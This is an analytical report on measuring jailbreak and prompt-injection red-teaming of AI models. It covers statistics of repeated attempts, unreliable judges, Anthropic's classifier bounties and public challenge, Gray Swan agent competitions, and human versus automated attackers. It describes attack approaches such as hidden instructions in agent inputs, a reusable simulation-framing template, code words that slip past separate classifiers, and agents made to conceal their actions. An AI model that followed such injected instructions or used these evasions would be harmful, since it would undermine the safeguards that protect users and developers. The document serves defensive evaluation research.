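The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had generated that many responses per goal with their jailbreaking method and picked the best. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for a rival method that had only one response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

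They also tested how well repetition works without any clever technique. They gave each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unaltered, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' comparison had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the apparent success of a sophisticated attack may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than its technique.

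The formula can be tested against results in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic reports them for one, ten and fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, which reuses attacks from public competitions. The predictions below start from each model's published rate at one attempt.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10, reported | k = 10, predicted | k = 15, reported | k = 15, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
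| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

All the predictions are too high. For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the gap. The card also reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that figure the formula gives 0.7% and 1.0%, as reported. Rounding cannot explain the gap for Fable 5, because even if the true rate at one attempt were as low as 0.55%, the formula would still predict 5.4% and 7.9%.

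Unequal difficulty among scenarios can explain this. If 12% of scenarios are vulnerable, 5% of attempts on those succeed, and no attempt on the rest ever does, the average success rate at one attempt is 0.6%. Ten attempts per scenario would break 40% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 4.8% of all scenarios, and fifteen would break 54%, or 6.4% of all scenarios. These figures are very close to Fable 5's. Later attempts add less because many target scenarios that are already broken or never will be. Other mixtures would fit equally well, so the match doesn't prove that unequal difficulty is the cause, but difficulty on the benchmark clearly varies. At fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer-use scenarios, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

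The card also gives Fable 5's attack success rate per run, as 1.13% when an older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 answered itself. Both are about twice the 0.6% reported for one attempt, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. With these higher rates, the formula would predict about 17% at fifteen attempts, which would make the gap much wider.

The error from assuming that attempts are independent grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer-use test, where a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would exceed 99% after 25 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200. Likewise, at a constant success rate of 9.26% per attempt, 200 attempts should have broken all 40 coding scenarios, but nine remained unbroken.

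Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using earlier jailbreaking data on 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with more attempts, in line with the formula. The average success rate over all prompts rose much more slowly, roughly as −log(ASR at *k*) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the kind of attack. The average rises this slowly when enough prompts have a success chance very close to zero. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the pattern because repeated attempts succeeded on every prompt.

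This regularity makes it possible to forecast a large attack from a small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success chances across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α measures how few very hard requests there are. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of about 2.5. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

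Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM with one attempt but better with fifteen. A report that gives results for only one value of *k* can therefore mislead readers about which attack is more dangerous. The forecasts assume an attacker who repeats the same procedure, unlike a person who learns from each failure.

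### What "no universal jailbreak" supports

Developers often report human testing in hours instead of attempts, and the most important result may be that nobody found anything. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *N* hours is e^(−λ*N*). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*N*, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate. At any higher rate, testers would have found at least one universal jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

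For Trajectory Labs' 74 hours, the upper bound is about 0.04 universal jailbreaks per hour, or one every 25 hours. For a 1,000-hour exercise, it is one every 333 hours. These are the highest rates reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. At the upper bound, 10,000 hours of equally skilled effort by the public would yield about 400 universal jailbreaks in the first case and 30 in the second, and other people could use any that were published.

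The same arithmetic applies to attempts. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate. But those attempts covered only 110 scenarios, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent evidence. Counting scenarios instead gives a bound of 2.7%, which is the safer figure. Neither bound covers kinds of attack that the test did not include.

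The assumption of a constant success rate probably doesn't hold for human testers. Testers learn, so the hundredth hour may be more productive than the first, and a short exercise may end before anyone understands the defences. A developer that fixes weaknesses during the exercise lowers the rate. Testers also share ideas, so ten people following the same lead for an hour search less widely than ten people working separately.

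Differences in skill may matter most. If one tester in ten can find a universal jailbreak in about ten hours and the others never will, a team of five has a 59% chance of including nobody who can, and giving that team more hours would not help. A developer that reports 74 hours without saying how many people worked them, or what those people had achieved before, leaves out much of what a reader needs.

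The competition data offer some support for a constant rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts over the whole event. But several curves became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. For two models, the sharp rises coincided with the discovery of widely reusable templates. A few skilled participants also disproportionately influenced the results. The totals include successes of any kind, even repeats of a known idea, so their steady rise is little evidence of how often someone finds a new technique that works almost everywhere, which is what "no universal jailbreak" refers to.

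### Time, discoveries and cost

*Time to first break* measures how long a tester needs for one success. It is easy to understand but hard to average, because some testers never succeed. If six of ten testers break a model after an average of five hours and the other four have not after twenty, the five-hour average describes only the six who succeeded. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they report the share surviving at each point in time. A red-teaming report could likewise give the share of testers who had not broken the model after one, five and twenty hours.

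The effort of an automated attacker can be measured in steps instead of hours. In Franco's tests, successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement, and further rounds added little, so running that attacker longer would be a poor substitute for trying a different one.

*Discovery rate per hour* counts findings against effort. Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks in 74 hours are about one every seven hours. Counting the four sessions that ended in a working exploit instead gives one every 18 or 19 hours, so this measure also depends on the threshold. It needs a rule about duplicates as well. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but 63 of the successful attacks they later analysed were near-identical versions of one template, all from the same participant. These are 63 successes but arguably only one discovery. The count of discoveries is more useful to a developer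 deciding what to fix.

*Cost to break* is the total spent on wages, computing and access to get one success. It is probably the most informative of the three measures for judging real threats, since a weakness that takes a specialist team three months to find worries a developer less than one that an amateur can find for $50. It is also the hardest to measure. The competition's $40,000 prize pool works out to under $5 per success, but that figure leaves out the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing, and it mixes weak models with strong ones. Cost also limits what researchers can measure. Franco dropped one type of attack against Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, so no success rate exists for it.

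### How judges err

Every measure above depends on someone correctly judging whether an attack worked. In the older human studies by Ganguli and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues, judges agreed only modestly, with kappa at or below about 0.5 in most comparisons. Agreement can be better on a simple yes-or-no verdict. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaking, human annotators graded the severity of each violation. The researchers then merged mild and severe violations because even experts dispute the boundary between them, and kappa for violation or no violation was 0.73. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts reached 95% agreement on whether older models had been jailbroken, but a plain percentage looks better than kappa because it includes chance agreement.

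AI judges vary much more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several of them with human majority votes on 596 responses. *Precision* is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that people confirm, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful responses but wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Three general-purpose models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The judge with a recall of 0.06 would miss 94% of successful attacks, making almost any model look safe.

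Newer models also disagree about which attacks succeeded. Franco had five models from five companies review 6,840 apparent successes. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of them as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0% as harmful. An attack counted only if at least four judges agreed. For one attack on Opus 4.8, 15.5% of the successes flagged by the first, faster scorer passed this review. The published success rate for that attack is 7.7%, but it would have been about 49% using the first scorer alone. The reported rate can therefore depend heavily on how strict the judging is, but agreement among AI judges cannot establish which of them is right.

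*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Even near-unanimous panels were sometimes wrong. The title overstates the problem, because people labelled only responses that a first AI judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies only to hard cases. Relying on a single automated judge is still risky, since people rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) The labels seem fairly reliable, as the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not verdicts. However, the labels measured willingness to comply, so a useless recipe could count as harmful.

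When an attack produces thousands of responses, the judge is more likely to flag at least one harmless response by mistake, and a single flag usually counts as success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true and the measured rate. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

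(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true-positive rate is another name for recall and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, however, and so reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This is why they recommend checking a judge separately for every model and every type of attack.

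The formula matters most for well-defended models. Suppose that 1% of attacks truly succeed and that the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. The measured success rate will be 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes will be false alarms. A developer that knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α, but at such low success rates a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the result. For rates below 1%, developers have little choice but to have people read every recorded success and a sample of the attacks that the judge marked as failures.

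## Public competitions and bug bounties

Public competitions and bug bounties invite hundreds of people to attack the same system and pay mainly for successful attacks. With that many entrants, someone may find an approach that a small hired team would not have considered. Together they can also make hundreds of thousands of attempts, enough to compare models whose attack success rates differ by only a percentage point or two.

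Entrants in public competitions and bug bounties are not a representative sample of real attackers. They decide whether to enter, which model to attack and when to give up, and someone who intends to use or sell a jailbreak has good reason not to enter. A low success rate therefore reflects both the strength of the system and the skill of the people who took part.

A small group does most of the red-teaming in public competitions, as in Anthropic's 2022 study. In the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes.

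### What larger prizes buy

Some of the best evidence on prizes comes from ordinary software security. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

Google's reviewers marked 4.7 reports a month as exceptional, up from 1.5, and the average payment for these reports rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Participants also found three more flaws a month in the most sensitive systems. The total number of flaws found rose by 37%, but the researchers could not establish that the higher rewards caused this. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. The extra finds came partly from existing participants who switched to more valuable targets and partly from a small group of unusually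 productive newcomers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally and respond little to money, while a minority of professionals go where the pay is best. Two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant change over the same period, which supports this interpretation but does not rule out other causes. The researchers also note that most reports lead to no confirmed flaw, and that in 2025 AI writing tools led to large numbers of worthless reports that sometimes overwhelmed reviewers.

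Larger prizes may not affect the search for jailbreaks in quite the same way as the search for software flaws. If they do, they mainly attract better attackers rather than more of them, and a $15,000 bounty that finds nothing is little evidence of what people would find for $100,000.

### Anthropic's invitation-only bounty

Anthropic has tested successive versions of one defence in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens the user's request, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The classifiers were meant to prevent universal jailbreaks that would help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

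For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants and counts 183 of those invited as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. The maximum payment for a report was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

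An AI grader scored each answer against a list of key facts taken from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it got at least half the helpful-only model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the grader required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five.

The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the bottom of the estimated range. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using testers' own reports, which they acknowledge may overstate the time.

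Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. Anthropic told them how the defence was built, and for most of the programme it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. But the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test therefore shows that very strict classifiers can withstand a large group of motivated people, which is much less useful than showing the same for classifiers a company could deploy.

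The scoring also affected what people did. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a forbidden question until it looked harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the partial successes probably look more serious than they were. Testers also spent some of the 4,720 hours on beating the grader instead of the classifiers. And because they were paid once an answer reached half the full detail, they had little reason to develop an attack further.

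One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it would make no difference to a real attacker which part of the system had failed.

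The choice of questions also affects the result. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, so one unusually hard question can prevent a finding that an easier list would have produced.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's web announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, also describes a second test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. By then, Anthropic had an improved version of the classifiers that increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

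Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the announcement gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, so more people may have tried. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entries did so on the last two:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, were the first to pass every level with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.
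- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels, but with a method that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed with a method that Anthropic called borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and on the last question Senft-Grupp had to supply parts of the answer.
- Andres Aldana also passed all eight levels without a universal method.

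Two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two entries, which brought the total to $55,000.

If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had passed. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though normally it could investigate repeat offenders and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but real attackers have far longer than a week.

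The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently on a second run. These errors probably did not change the list of winners, because Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

The bounty found no universal jailbreak and the public challenge found one, but these results alone are weak evidence that the public version was weaker. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty's testers would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours, or about 8% if the borderline case also counts. The two tests also used different questions and rules. The public version may well have been weaker, however, since it refused far less.

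### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four defences, again with paid testers on HackerOne. The first was Anthropic's later implementation of the original design, with separate classifiers for requests and replies. Testers had learned to exploit this separation, for example by having the model reply in innocent code words that made sense only alongside the request. The second defence therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. The third saved money by having a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. The fourth, intended for everyday use, replaced the cheap classifier with a *probe*, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity.

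Testers tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got it to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Defence | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
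| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found no attack that got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. They took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability.

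The discovery rates fall steadily down the table, but they are based on very few finds. Even if the production system were as easy to break as the original design, it would have had at most one of their 14 combined finds about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer defences combined, which had 8 finds in 993,000 queries. That is less than half the original design's rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, but the data are not sufficient to rank them against each other.

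Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two defences. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes. Judging by Google's experience, the larger reward probably brought stronger attacks. But Anthropic also paid less for incomplete attacks, so testers had less reason to report an attack that answered only six questions, even though it would still have counted as high-risk.

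The improvements in computing use and refusal rate are much clearer. The production system needed 3.5% of the original design's extra computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Such a system is practical to run all the time, unlike the prototype that refused 44%.

In the bounty, no single attack got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But in a footnote that may contain the paper's most important result, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters had therefore made more than half a million queries without finding something that more skilled or better-equipped people could find. The production system may have similar weaknesses. Testers found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,736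 hours, but that only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one every 580 hours for similar testers.

When Anthropic announced the new system in January 2026, it said a bug bounty on the old one had found one universal jailbreak. This seems to refer to the public challenge, because the invitation-only bounty found none. The announcement also omits four attacks that later got the model to answer every question at half detail and that the technical paper calls universal.

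### Two competitions on AI agents

Gray Swan has run two large competitions that test many developers' models under the same rules. In the first, held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. They could attack through the chat or hide instructions in material the agent read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. The second competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only hidden instructions and usually required entrants to make the agent conceal what it had done.

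| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Prompt-injection competition, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

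Around 97% of attempts failed in both competitions, but some succeeded against every model. In the agent challenge, entrants broke every model in every scenario. The top five entrants all finished with exactly 924 unique breaks, so speed decided their order (Gray Swan, 2025). That was probably the maximum available, in which case the contest could not measure how many more breaks the most skilled attackers might have found.

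The prize rules affected where entrants spent their time. The agent challenge ranked them by unique breaks, so once they had broken a model in one scenario, they gained more by moving on. They made about 119,000 attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, and 57,000 against Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest. A break took an average of 68 attempts against the most resistant model and 15 against the least resistant. OpenAI's o3 was added late and received only about 14,000 attempts. By then the entrants had weeks of practice, which may have inflated the 2.5% attack success rate against it.

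Participants in the second competition could not choose models by reputation, because each saw the models under different random names. Most models also faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. The large differences between models are therefore likely to be real. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's attack success rate and its score on a hard science test, and with 13 models this link could easily be chance. The developer's training methods seem to matter more, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the lowest rates.

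Neither competition measures how often attacks succeed in everyday use. In the second, attackers could read the conversation before writing their instructions and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models. But attackers had only one chance to influence each conversation, so they could not build up an attack gradually. The researchers regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind.

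Hidden instructions were much more effective than direct requests in the agent challenge, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7% (Zou et al.). Both figures are above the overall rate of about 3.4%, so neither can be a share of all attempts, and the gap between them is more informative than the figures themselves.

### Attacks that work on several models

An attack that works on one model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against all 13 of its models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent challenge had already shown the same pattern, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

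Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on well-defended models exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. Another possible reason, which they partly acknowledge, is that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. An attack that eventually beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten several easier models, so it would transfer to them. In either case, a developer with a strong model learns little from attacks devised against weak ones.

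Some attacks also transfer between tasks. In the second competition, one participant used a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the agent challenge, a single-message template broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios. Once someone publishes such a template, people with little skill can use it, which is a good reason to rate it as more serious than an attack that works only once.

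### How winning attacks become a benchmark

A competition is expensive to repeat for every new model, so organisers keep some of the successful attacks and replay them. For the agent challenge, Zou and colleagues applied a stricter AI judge, then kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine per combination, for a total of 2,679. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a version with 1,804 selected attacks and reported that the model was its most robust to date on this test.

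Scores on such a benchmark are not comparable with success rates in the competition. Every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model, so the set excludes the failed attempts that made up most of the competition. The 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% in the competition, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5%.

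The selection also puts the competition's target models at a disadvantage compared with models outside the competition, because each target is tested again on some attacks that were chosen because they beat it. Dziemian and colleagues included these attacks when they calculated each model's score.

This makes a large difference for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% rate corresponds to about 67 successful attacks. The set includes 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it, and when the researchers replayed such attacks on the Claude models, at least half worked again. Between 22 and 44 of the 67 successes therefore came from those 44 attacks. Without those attacks, its rate would be between 0.9% and 1.7%. An equally robust model that had not been in the competition would probably score between those figures and 2.5%, and so would wrongly look more robust than Opus 4.5.

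The effect is proportionally smaller for weaker models. The attack success rate was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a target, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set contains 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even if all of them worked again, excluding them would only reduce that model's rate to about 37%. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects a real improvement, although attackers had weeks to adapt to Gemini 2.5 Pro and no time to adapt to its successor.

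The benchmark may also overstate the robustness of later models from developers that took part. Gray Swan gave the developers that worked on the second competition the attacks on their own models, and gave the sponsors of the agent challenge the full dataset. Developers can train new models on this data, which is one of the main benefits of a competition, but those models may then resist the known attacks better than new ones. Keeping the benchmark private, as Zou and colleagues planned to do, does not prevent this when developers already have many of the attacks.

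Most attacks in the set were developed against weak models, because people beat those models more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 for only 44. Attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, so as models improve, they can get very low scores mostly by resisting attacks that were never a threat to them.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target, and that competitions help supply new attacks. Gray Swan plans to hold new competitions every quarter. But each update to a test makes scores harder to compare over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable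 5, while the later Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models. The most likely explanation is that the later attacks were harder, and a reader comparing scores from different cards could easily mistake the change in the test for a change in the models.

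## Human and automated attackers compared on the same targets

Automated attackers cost far less to run than people, so a developer needs to know whether they find the same weaknesses. Several studies since 2024 have tested both on the same AI systems. People did better in 2024, but software did better in 2026. However, people and software seldom worked under the same conditions, which partly explains nearly every result.

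### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison needs six things to be the same for people and software.

| Condition | What both sides need |
|---|---|
| Target | The same version of the model, with the same safeguards and settings |
| Goals | The same list of forbidden questions or actions |
| Feedback | The same information after each attempt, such as the full reply, a score or only a refusal |
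| Budget | Comparable numbers of attempts, hours or dollars |
| Judge | The same judge and the same threshold for success |
| Who counts | The best attacker, the average attacker or the whole group, chosen the same way on both sides |

Budget is the hardest condition to equalise between human and automated attackers. A program can make thousands of attempts in the time a person writes ten, so it has the advantage when both get the same hours, while allowing both the same number of attempts favours the person. Equal spending is probably the most useful basis for a developer deciding what to pay for, but the total has to include the cost of building the program, which studies rarely report.

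Whether human testers are scored individually or as a group can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose ten testers each achieve three of ten goals, and together they achieve all ten. An automated attacker that achieves six outperforms the average tester but not the group.

### Conversations against single messages

Early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. A 2024 study by Scale AI shows that they could perform far worse than people.

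*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Up to three experienced red-teamers worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. A second or third person tried only if the earlier attempts failed. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

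| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (alters the model's internal activity) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT (trains the model against disturbances to its internal activity) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also broke the fourth defence, a commercial system called CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests. The automated attacks scored 0% against it, but that figure comes from a paper by CYGNET's own developer. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the tests may have used different standing instructions.

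For the other three defences, human and automated attackers had the same target and goals. Two of the automated attacks got more feedback because they could read the model's weights, while people saw only a chat window. The judging was slightly stricter for people. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to accept every success, but for human attacks the tester also had to rate the attack a success first. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had accepted. Both differences favoured the automated attacks, so neither can explain why people did better.

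Differences in cost and conversation length could explain why people did better than the automated attacks. Li and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. More importantly, every automated attack was a single message, while people could talk to the model for as long as their time allowed. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The study therefore shows that these defences were weak against multi-turn human attacks, but not that people would have beaten automated attacks that also used several turns. A method for automated multi-turn attacks already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet public. They say their results do not establish that human red-teaming is superior.

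The study is better evidence that scores from automated attacks poorly predict how well a defence withstands human attackers. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, yet people broke it more often. Some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying, were also harder to elicit with automated attacks than with human ones.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried to recover biological knowledge that a training method was meant to remove from the model. People succeeded on 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined. This comparison is less fair than the main one because the researchers removed the 30-minute limit after the testers struggled with it, let the testers choose their questions, and stopped after 240 hours in total.

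### Users who chose their own method

A much larger dataset from the following year seems to support the opposite conclusion. The AI security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where anyone can try to extract secrets from protected language models or make them break their rules. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days. "Automated" here mostly means that a user wrote a program to send requests, with or without an AI attacker.

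The researchers treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases that involved any automation and in 47.6% of those done entirely by hand. Only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, involved automation.

Both groups had the same target, goals and judge, because each challenge checked automatically whether the user had obtained the secret. (Dreadnode replaced the model behind some challenges during the period.) The groups made very different numbers of attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These figures match the total for the whole dataset almost exactly if they are averages per case. They cannot be averages per session, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice that total.

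On that reading, users with programs made about 59 times as many attempts per challenge as manual users and were about one and a half times as likely to succeed. Manual users solved one challenge for roughly every 17 attempts, and users with programs solved one for every 680. Automation did better per user but much worse per attempt. Which measure matters depends on whether the defender can limit attempts, for example by closing accounts that send hundreds of suspicious requests.

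The way the researchers sorted sessions also favoured automation. They had no record of who had used a program, so they inferred it from the number and timing of requests, then had AI models read some of the sessions. Their first rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who sent three messages out of curiosity would count as a manual failure, while someone who failed by hand and then wrote a program that succeeded would count as an automated success.

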